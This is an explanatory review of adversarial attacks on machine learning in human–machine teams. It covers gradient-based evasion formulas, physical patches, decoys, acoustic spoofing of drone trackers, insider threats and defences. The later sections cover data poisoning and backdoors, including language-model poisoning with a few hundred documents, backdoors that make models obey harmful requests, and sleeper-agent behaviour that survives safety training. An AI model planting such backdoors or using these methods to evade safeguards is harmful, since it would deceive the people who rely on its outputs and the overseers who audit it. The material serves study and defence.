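# Adversarial and Insider Attacks on Machine Learning in Human–Machine Teams

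## Human–machine teams and where their learned components can be attacked

A human–machine team is a group of people and automated systems that share a task, in which the people can accept, question or override the machine's output. Examples include a radiologist reading scans that software has marked, a driver supervising a car that steers itself, a security analyst reviewing emails that a filter flagged as suspicious, and a military analyst confirming vehicles that a program detected in drone footage. The machine usually relies on a *learned component*, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

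Learned components fail in ways that other software does not, and adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can provoke those failures on purpose. An outsider may alter the model's input, and a supplier may deliver a model with hidden behavior. An *insider*, a person who misuses legitimate access to the model, its data, its code or its settings, may change the model directly. Most research in the field covers only how attacks make the model's output wrong. In a team, somebody still has to act on that output, and there is much less evidence on whether people notice that something is wrong.

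Researchers use the word "team" loosely. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, describe a partnership in pursuit of a shared objective, which they rate high in human involvement and low to medium in machine autonomy. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments and found five main kinds of team, so they doubt that findings about one kind apply to another. Many of the experiments used video games, but in 18 the person accepted or rejected a machine's recommendation and made the final decision, the arrangement that matters most here.

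### Training and use

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. To train a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs, for example, developers collect thousands of photographs in which people have drawn a box around every vehicle. A program then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the loss, a score that measures how far the model's answers are from those boxes. The developers test the result on photographs they held back. Once deployed, the model receives new photographs without boxes and returns its own, typically each with a confidence score.

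The model learns whatever regularities separate the labelled vehicles from everything else, because no one gives it a definition of a vehicle. Some of these regularities may mean nothing to a person. Vassilev and colleagues give this as one possible explanation of why a change to an image too small for a person to notice can change a model's answer. Learning from data in this way also explains why there are two broad kinds of attack. An *evasion attack* changes the model's input during use so that it gives a wrong output. *Poisoning* corrupts the training data so that the model learns to give a wrong output before it goes into service.

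The vehicle finder is a *perception model*, a learned component that turns sensor data into labels such as "vehicle" or "tumour". A *decision aid* is a learned component that ranks, summarises or recommends, leaving a person to decide. It might order the day's detections by urgency or condense forty field reports into a paragraph. An analyst can check a label by looking at the picture, but checking a ranking or summary properly means going back to the reports and redoing much of the work. Decision aids built on language models are also open to *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in the material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

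### From sensor to action

A small image-analysis cell might review drone footage of a road. A detector puts a box around anything it labels a vehicle, and every box above a set confidence appears on an analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or rejects each one. Confirmed vehicles go onto a commander's map, and the commander sends a patrol or orders a strike.

The cell is a simplified example, invented to keep the stages separate. Real systems are large and combine many sensors and models. The US military's main platform of this kind, Maven Smart System, fuses intelligence data and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. A Pentagon official credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

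Three sorts of attacker can get at the cell, in different places.

| Stage | Outsider | Data or model supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Plants altered images where developers will collect them | Corrupts the data, or the model itself, before delivery | Changes data, labels or training code |
| Sensor | Changes the scene in front of the camera | Usually has no access | Redirects the camera or substitutes footage |
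| Model | Sends it test queries, if it has an open interface | Relies on behaviour hidden in it earlier | Replaces the model or changes its confidence threshold |
| Display | Needs to break in first | Has access only if it also supplies the display software | Hides, delays or reorders boxes |
| Human check | Wears the analyst down with false alarms | Usually has no access | Misleads the analyst, or is the analyst |
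| Action | Needs to break in first | Usually has no access | Alters the record after the analyst has confirmed it |

The outsider mostly tampers with the scene and with public data. The supplier acts early and then has to wait. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations increasingly build on models trained by others, which gives suppliers more opportunities to attack. Only the insider can reach every row, including the last, where a false entry faces no further checks.

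The kind of error an attack causes matters as much as where the attack occurs. If the detector labels a haystack as a vehicle, a box appears on the screen and the analyst can reject it. If the detector misses a real vehicle, no box appears, and the analyst can find the vehicle only by also searching the raw footage, which is the work the detector was meant to save. Having a human confirm every detection therefore protects against false alarms but does very little against an attacker who hides objects from the detector.

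### What attackers want, what they can reach and what they know

For models that predict or classify, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into three categories. An attack on *availability* keeps people from getting timely and reliable service, for example by making a detector too slow or too inaccurate to use. An attack on *integrity* makes the model produce the output the attacker wants, such as "truck" for a tank. An attack on *privacy* extracts information about the training data or the model, such as which of the attacker's vehicles the detector has learned to recognise. For generative models, which produce text or images, they add *misuse*, where the attacker gets around the developers' restrictions on the model. Wrong actions come mainly from attacks on integrity. The categories overlap in a team, though, because analysts will stop paying attention to a detector that raises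 enough false alarms, which makes it effectively unavailable even if it is still running.

Access comes next. The taxonomy lists six capabilities:

- control of training data;
- control of the model's parameters;
- control of the data the model receives in use, which Vassilev and colleagues call testing data;
- control of source code;
- query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see the answers;
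- a "label limit", which is really a restriction: the attacker can slip examples into the training data but cannot choose their labels.

That last limit helps the defender less than it might seem to, because an attack that works under it leaves every label correct, so a reviewer who audits the labels will find nothing wrong.

Most attacks need only some of these capabilities. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. To plant one through the data, an attacker must control training data, and to set it off they must also control the model's later inputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires both. Someone with access to the training code can also plant a backdoor, which is a particular worry when an organisation outsources model training.

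An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. *Gray-box* attacks lie between, for instance when the attacker knows the design but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. That reasoning is fair for outsiders, but an engineer who maintains the detector needs white-box knowledge to do the job, so this level of knowledge is normal for insiders. The taxonomy classifies attackers by what they can do and what they know, and an insider may hold most of the capabilities it lists at once.

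Attackers in the field often use cruder methods than those described above. Vassilev and colleagues recount a case, first reported by Apruzzese and colleagues, of a commercial phishing web page detector that passes uncertain cases to security analysts, which makes it a human–machine team much like the image cell. Among 4,600 pages marked uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of the 100 showed the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. The 2% figure excludes any phishing pages that the detector confidently classified as legitimate, because those would not have been passed to analysts.

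### The chance that an attack ends in a wrong action

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, put the central point briefly: attacks that fool the model are "only halfway successful". One way to make this exact is to split the chance of a wrong action into three factors:

P(wrong action) = P(attack reaches the model) × P(model errs, given that) × P(person acts on the error, given that)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an enemy sets out decoys to draw a strike onto an empty field. The drone flies over them half the time. When it does, the detector labels them as vehicles 80% of the time, and the analyst confirms 30% of those false detections. The analyst therefore confirms a decoy as a vehicle in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12 of attempts, or about one in eight.

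A laboratory paper on the same decoys would report the 0.8. But with the first two factors fixed, the product can range from 0, if the analyst rejects every false box, to 0.40, if the analyst confirms them all. Halving the analyst's error rate to 0.15 lowers the product to 0.06, as would halving the detector's error rate. A team that cannot retrain its detector, presumably including most teams that buy one, may be able to change only the last factor.

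Multiplying the three factors does not assume that the events are independent, because each factor is conditional on the one before. The last factor must therefore be the rate at which people act on the machine's error when the machine has just made it and shown it to them. Acting on the machine's output is called *reliance*. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so someone can distrust a detector and still press "confirm". For a hidden vehicle, acting on the error means carrying on as if the road were empty, and the factor could be close to 1. The factor also rises when the analyst's check draws on the same corrupted source as the detector, so that both fail together (a *common-cause failure*). The formula describes one attempt that passes through the model and then the person, so it does not cover an insider who edits the map afterwards.

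### Why the last factor is the least studied

Part of the reason is that studying people takes more work. A researcher with a public dataset and a graphics card can measure how often a model errs under attack, and repeat the measurement overnight. To measure how often people act on those errors, the researcher must recruit people, preferably trained ones, and give them something like their real workload, and the result then applies only to those people at that pace. Fan and colleagues list four things besides the model's performance that affect how much people rely on it: their confidence in their own judgement, the risk of the task, its complexity, and the time available. The findings on complexity conflict. Some studies report more trust on simple tasks, some report more on complex ones, and some report the least trust on tasks of intermediate complexity.

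Habit also plays a part. Fan and colleagues argue that the field grew up around fully autonomous systems, where a wrong output is a wrong action, so the third factor is 1 by definition. They say that even studies involving people mostly show the same altered input to a person and a model separately and record whether each is fooled. Those results are useful, but they don't measure the quantity in the formula, because the person never sees the model's answer. *When AI Persuades* (2026) likewise describes most work as aimed at the model itself, with a "smaller but growing" body on human decisions.

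Fan and colleagues, who go on to simulate attacks timed to a user's trust, also tried to measure the gap. They started with a list of papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept for years, and took the 9,275 entries from 2021 to 2025. Selecting papers with at least one keyword such as "human", "trust", "behavior" or "confidence" in the title or abstract left 5,719 (they report using 15 keywords, but their printed list has 14). They then used a language model to turn each abstract into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with short descriptions of six human-related topics, using a similarity cut-off of 0.4. After a final check by hand, nine papers remained that engaged meaningfully with human factors, or about one in a thousand of the original entries. Four were about trust, three about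 ethical and social implications, and two about human perception. They found none under "impact on decision-making" or "human-in-the-loop", the two topics closest to the third factor.

The exact figure is somewhat doubtful. 62% of the list matched the keywords, probably because words like "confidence" and "behavior" are common in papers about models alone, so nearly all the narrowing came from the similarity cut-off and the reading by hand. Fan and colleagues do not say how many papers each of those steps removed. A paper that tested people but didn't mention them in its abstract would have been dropped early. Their table also shows no papers for 2021, yet their bibliography includes a study from that year in which Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested both human readers and a diagnostic model on adversarial images, so either Carlini's list lacked that study or the filter dropped it.

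The count is also out of date. It includes 2,717 papers from 2024 but only 646 from 2025, so it must stop early in 2025. The whole list had reached 13,697 entries when Carlini's updates ended in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, and the university's continuation of the list had added 2,806 more by 1 September 2026. Still, only a very large error in the count would change the conclusion, since the share would be just under 1% even if Fan and colleagues had missed nine relevant papers for every one they found.

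## Deceiving a perception model through what its sensors see

An outsider who cannot break into a system can still change what its sensors record. A pattern on a vehicle's roof, a decoy in a field or a sound that disturbs a camera mount can each cause a perception model to assign the wrong label. These are evasion attacks, which succeed very often in digital tests, where the attacker edits the image itself. Researchers disagree about how often they succeed outdoors, against a moving camera and an unfamiliar model.

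### Why small changes add up

An image reaches a model as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The simplest kind of model multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the model answers "vehicle" whenever s is above zero. It has 100 inputs, every weight is either +1 or −1, and a photograph of a real vehicle scores 3. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.05. The attacker lowers every input with a weight of +1 by 0.05 and raises every input with a weight of −1 by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.05, so all 100 together lower it by 100 × 0.05 = 5, from 3 to −2, and the model no longer reports a vehicle.

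Random noise of the same size does far less, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. If each input moved up or down by 0.05 at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, a tenth as much as under the aimed change. The gap widens as inputs are added, because the effect of the aimed change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while that of noise grows only in proportion to √n. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has about 150,000 inputs, so the aimed change would shift the score nearly 390 times as much as noise. A model can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail when an attacker chooses how each input changes.

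Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Near a given image, the loss L changes roughly in a straight line, and its gradient, ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss rises as each input increases. To raise the loss as much as possible without changing any input by more than ε, the attacker moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction makes the loss go up:

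x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

With ε = 0.05, this formula exactly reproduces the attack on the 100 inputs. One network that Goodfellow and his co-authors tested misclassified 89.4% of the examples they made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so its confidence scores did not indicate the errors.

The straight line is only an approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, examined how networks behave on the way from an image to its adversarial version and found that they bend more in that direction than in a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The explanation still shows how many tiny changes can add up, but one long step may go astray if the gradient changes along the way. Attackers get around this by taking smaller steps, of size α, and recomputing the gradient after each:

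xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

Here Π brings any input that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models for Cancer Imaging*, found that taking repeated steps was more effective than taking a single step against three models that classify scans as cancerous or not. They set ε at 0.004, which is about one step on a 256-level brightness scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT scans, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI scans. Each pair of figures adds up to roughly 100%, as it would if the attack had reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones.

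### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker needs the model itself to compute its gradient. Someone with only query access can instead send altered inputs and watch how the answers change. Someone without query access can train a substitute model, attack the substitute and hope that the attack also works on the real target. Researchers call this *transfer*, and it can work because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns.

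In the RAND Corporation study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They attacked a small network that sorts tiny photographs into ten kinds of object, with 73% accuracy on clean images.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
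| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping everything secret raised the defender's accuracy by only ten points. The experiment favoured the attacker, though, because the attacker could edit every pixel and trained the substitute model on pictures much like the target's. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training pictures to make them less like the target's, accuracy under attack rose slightly, to 20%.

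Transfer was much weaker in a test on trackers, the models that let a drone follow a chosen person. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) designed umbrella patterns to mislead these models and first tested the patterns on recorded video. Their strongest kind of pattern scored 53.6% against the models it was made for and 4.0% against others, on a success measure that averages over strict and lenient thresholds. A simpler kind scored 33.9% and 13.1%.

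### Patches, camouflage, decoys and spoofing

Outdoors, an attacker can rarely edit pixels and has to change the scene instead. An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern optimised to mislead a model when it appears in the image. It can be conspicuous, because it only has to fool the model. *Adversarial camouflage* spreads a pattern over a whole vehicle so that some of it shows from every side. A *decoy* is an object that passes for something valuable. *Sensor spoofing* interferes with the sensor, so the model receives a false signal or a view of the wrong place.

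People can spot some of these attacks more easily than others. An analyst who looks at a patched truck sees a truck with an odd roof. A good decoy can fool both the analyst and the detector because they rely on the same picture, which makes this a common-cause failure. Zhang and colleagues point out that spoofing, in which a radio emitter inserts false information into a radar image, could also deceive both people and software. An enemy who has such an emitter therefore gains nothing by deceiving only the software.

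The attack in *Banshee* (2026) uses sound to disturb a drone's stabilised camera, which makes the tracking software switch to a different target. In flight, it worked in 60% of attempts against the built-in tracker of an industrial drone whose software the attackers did not know. The drone hovered at only about five metres, and background noise made the attack harder.

The optimised umbrellas and sounds come from researchers testing equipment that they built or bought, so they are evidence of what an attacker could do, but not a record of an enemy doing it. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found are documented attacks on a working detector. Armies used decoys and camouflage long before learned components existed, and Zhang and colleagues point to the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept finding ways to defeat each other's radio and radar.

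### Distance, angle and weather

A printed pattern works only if the camera can make it out. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, worked through the geometry for a decal on a vehicle's roof. Their pattern has 256 cells across a panel 2 metres wide. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the whole panel is about 36 pixels wide, so the number of cells across each pixel is

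256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.2

and the camera blends them together. The higher the camera, the more of the pattern disappears.

The decal was designed in simulation, with full knowledge of a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. The results count only vehicles that the model could find without the decal. Viewed from almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded against 69.1% of them from 19–30 metres, 18.2% from 30–40 metres, 6.7% from 40–50 metres and 3.6% from 50–63 metres. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Time of day made less difference.

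A single decal also has to work on every vehicle and from every viewpoint. Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate printable pattern to each of 24 frames, and the attack succeeded in all of them. Their all-purpose decal succeeded in 41.7% of the same frames. A picture in which a model misses a vehicle may therefore show a pattern that works only in that picture.

Bad weather hinders the defender as well as the attacker. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added simulated rain, snow, fog and brightness changes to aerial photographs of cars. Without any adversarial patch, the detector's mean average precision, a 0-to-100 score for finding objects and placing boxes around them correctly, fell from 56.22 to 34.15.

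In the original photographs, an optimised roof patch cut the same score from 56.22 to 5.98. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20.01, or 72% of that fall. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. Their figures for the detector's confidence support this, because the random pattern accounts for only about 40% of the fall in confidence. But for a team that needs to find cars, most of the damage came from covering part of the roof, whatever the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues found the same effect with four detectors, where between half and nine tenths of the decal's apparent success came from the presence of an object of that size. Tests without a dummy patch can therefore badly overstate the effect of optimisation.

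### RAND's sceptical case

In the RAND study's scenario, the US military searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. Software screens the data, and people review only what it detects. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the enemy could hide the asset from the software and concluded that such attacks pose less risk than academic research implies.

Zhang and colleagues' main outdoor test used a Jeep, which a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, the best case for an attacker. Digital versions of the patches reduced detection to nearly zero. Printed versions, placed on the Jeep or along its route, confused the detectors only up to about 100 feet (30 metres). Success dropped at roughly the same distance in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at the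 distances from which military aircraft observe, an effective patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, too large for a vehicle to carry.

Video makes hiding harder still. At 30 frames per second, a patch that works in 99% of frames fails about once every 1/(30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track a vehicle. This calculation favours the defender because it assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between failures could be much longer.

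Zhang and colleagues also found that simple methods could match or beat sophisticated ones. For radar, they simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. Placing reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, though retraining brought it back to 56. For audio, they tested a speaker-identification system that was right 82% of the time. An advanced adversarial attack lowered its accuracy to 70%, static to 56%, and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the adversarial attack was designed for transcription software, but it suggests that an enemy has little need for advanced adversarial attacks.

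Their main technical advice is to combine sensors, since a printed patch doesn't affect radar. But they warn against a simple majority vote among the sensors, and cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Nobody had attacked the car, yet two of its three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. The software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her previous movements each time.

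Others share the scepticism. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that academic attacks may fail in real situations, and that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical for someone who already has access. The National Academies, in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), describe strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. By contrast, an older report from Harvard's Belfer Center warned that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light.

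### How the sceptical case holds up

The best physical evidence against RAND's conclusion about overhead detection was published before its report. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patches on and around three real cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 metres, both above RAND's 30-metre limit. The detector's scores for the cars fell by 25% to 80% (the paper's text gives 85%, but the largest fall in its results table is 80%). Differences in the patches, cameras and detectors could help explain why these patches worked from higher up.

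Lowering a car's detection score hides the car only if the score falls below the detector's reporting threshold. If a car scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a 25% cut leaves the score at about 0.68 and the car still appears on the analyst's screen, while an 80% cut lowers it to 0.18 and the car disappears. In their outdoor tests, Du and colleagues compared patched cars with bare ones, not with cars carrying a random pattern, so covering the roof may account for part of the drop in score.

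The 2026 work on overhead patches does little to strengthen the case against RAND. Woo and Lee's table of physical results repeats Du and colleagues' measurements from 2021, so it adds no new outdoor evidence. Shrestha and colleagues ran a new test, photographing printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles from scaled heights. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the decal never hid the vehicle. But this sample is too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation gave for views from nearly overhead. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5% only when p reaches 0.133.

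The drones that Xie and colleagues target follow a person by keeping the tracker's box around that person at a constant size. The pattern on the umbrella makes the tracker shrink its box onto a small part of the umbrella. A smaller box normally means that the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer, where its camera gets a better view of the pattern.

Xie and colleagues tested umbrellas on three commercial drones, flying each drone ten times without access to its software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in six flights, and within 6 metres in three. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight, but both started only about 2 metres away. With only ten flights per drone, six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial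 drones, and its pattern resembles a standing person. The umbrella may therefore act partly as a decoy, with the tracker following the small picture of a person instead of the real one.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving, although the attackers had no access to the model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the first large-scale test of commercial sign readers, found that some attacks always worked against certain functions, but that attacks overall succeeded much less often than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign's location once they detect it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker would have to keep it undetected throughout the car's approach, while a false sign might need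 to be detected only briefly.

RAND's conclusion is therefore fairly well supported for the problem it studied, hiding a vehicle from a distant aircraft with a printed pattern. It does not apply to consumer drones or cars, whose cameras come close enough to see the pattern clearly. It also does not cover decoys, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work. They noted that decoys could overwhelm the people who review detections, and that every decoy the team recognised would become a training example.

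### What the technical defences guarantee

*Adversarial training* builds the attack into the learning process. At each step, the developers search for a small change that makes the model err badly, then adjust the model to get the altered image right:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and δ for the change to the image. The method gives no guarantee, because the search may miss the worst change and an attacker may use a kind of change the developers never tried. It also takes a lot of computation and tends to lower accuracy on clean images.

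*Certified robustness* provides a proof that no attack within a set limit can change an image's label. In the example with 100 inputs, changes of up to 0.05 each can move the score by at most 5, so an image that scores 6 will keep its label, but one that scores 3 cannot be certified. Calculating the largest possible movement exactly is usually too slow for a deep network, so developers calculate an upper bound instead. If that bound is too loose, they cannot certify some images that are in fact safe.

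A certificate covers only the changes that its authors specified. Some methods cover patches up to a given size, but a certificate against tiny pixel changes doesn't cover a patch, let alone a decoy. A certificate also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, even if the label was wrong to begin with. Xie and colleagues add that existing certified methods and adversarial training mostly defend against misclassification, and that they knew of no work applying either to trackers.

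*Input detectors* try to recognise altered images before the model classifies them. Joel and colleagues' best detector identified images from the repeated attack with 100% accuracy for CT scans and mammograms and 90% for MRI scans. It did worse on smaller changes, which also did less harm. They then compared defences on an equal mix of clean and altered images:

| Defence | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
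|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

No defence was best throughout, and using both helped only with CT scans. The detector's figures leave out the altered images it caught, which received no diagnosis. Hospital staff would have to read or repeat those scans, so an attacker who could no longer cause wrong answers could still create a lot of work.

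These figures come from attacks similar to those the detectors were trained on, and a determined attacker will adapt. Xie and colleagues tested detectors that check whether a tracked object moves and looks consistent over time. One caught most of the ordinary umbrella attacks but very few of those designed to evade such checks. Another raised a false alarm 66.3% of the time when a person carried a normal umbrella, which would give operators good reason to ignore its alarms.

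## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can poison the training data chooses part of what a model learns, often long before anyone uses the model, whereas an adversarial patch has to exploit what the model has already learned. The mark that later causes the error can be quite simple, because training has tied it to the wrong answer.

Some poisoning just makes a model worse. If an attacker mislabels a large share of the photographs used to train a vehicle finder, it will miss vehicles of every sort, and the developers will probably notice when they test it. *Targeted poisoning* aims at a single case, such as one patient's scans or one sender's emails. Tests will expose it only if they happen to include that case. A backdoor works on any input that the attacker can mark with the trigger. (Corrupting the reference documents that a decision aid looks up during use is a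 different attack, because it leaves the training data alone.)

### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose an attacker wants the image cell's detector to overlook certain trucks. The attacker gets photographs into the training data that show vehicles with a yellow square on the roof and no box drawn around them. Only the vehicles without boxes have the square, so the model learns to treat it as a sign that there is no vehicle. The developers test the model on ordinary photographs without yellow squares, and it passes. Months later, the model fails to draw a box on the analyst's screen around a truck with a yellow square on its roof.

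Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this kind of attack in *BadNets*. They built backdoored classifiers, first for handwritten digits and then for US street signs. They showed that a customer who outsources training could receive a network that performs very well on the customer's own test samples but badly on inputs the attacker has chosen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme on finding backdoors, and it reports that the *BadNets* backdoor could survive even when a developer retrained the network for a related task.

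### Why test accuracy reveals nothing

Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data amounts to the following:

minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y) over the clean data + ρ × average of L(θ, τ(x), π(y)) over the poisoned data

As before, L is the loss and θ the model's parameters. The other symbols follow *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026): τ(x) is the input x with the trigger added, π(y) is the output the attacker wants in place of the correct y, and ρ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

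The first term falls as the model gets ordinary inputs right, and the second falls as it gives the attacker's answer to inputs with the trigger. A large network can usually lower both, because clean photographs without yellow squares barely constrain what the model does when a yellow square appears. Training can therefore shrink the second term with almost no increase in the first, even if ρ is tiny.

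Test accuracy depends only on how the model handles clean data, the kind in the first term. Suppose two vehicle finders both have a clean loss of 0.10. One has a loss of 4 on the poisoned examples, so it still finds the marked trucks, while the other has a loss of 0.01 on them and nearly always misses the trucks. Both get the same test score, and a bigger test set would only measure their clean loss more precisely.

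A few marked trucks might turn up in the test set by chance, but they can't lower the accuracy by more than their share of the photographs. Two among 10,000 would lower it by at most 0.02 percentage points. If the developers take their test photographs from the same poisoned collection, the marked trucks in the test set have the attacker's labels, so the backdoored model scores slightly higher than a clean one.

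Researchers who plant their own backdoors use two other measures. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's output, and the false-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. A defender needs to know the trigger to compute the first rate and the attacker's output to compute the second.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

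Earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large language models would then be difficult targets, because even a small percentage of their training data is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers.

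The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase.

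The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Controlling 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

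The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a general model into an assistant. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that attacks on language models that use software tools also depend on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

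Producing gibberish is about as simple as a planted behaviour can be, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the stages that make a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

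Other evidence suggests that some backdoors last. Reese and colleagues describe a study in which poisoning 0.1% of the original training text still had measurable effects after post-training for three of the four goals tested. They also describe the "sleeper agents" experiments, in which planted behaviour withstood several kinds of safety training, and training against attacks sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger. But the researchers in those experiments did not plant their backdoors in the original training text, so the results don't show whether a backdoor planted with the 250 documents would have lasted.

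The finding that collecting more good data does not reliably dilute the bad may also hold for a vehicle detector trained on a few thousand photographs, but it would be a mistake to apply the number 250 there.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made the poison work. One experiment used a small network that could already read handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network read 9.8% of them as 7.

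When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without that patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network still classified almost none of the unpatched digits as 7. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the rise.

In the poisoned images, the patch always appears on a digit from 0 to 4, so training on these images alone does not establish whether the label 7 goes with the patch or with the digit's shape. The clean images show the same shapes with their correct labels, so only the patch consistently predicts a 7, and it then works on other digits too. The attack on the digits 0 to 4 succeeded almost every time with or without the clean data, so in this experiment clean data extended the backdoor to other digits but did not create it.

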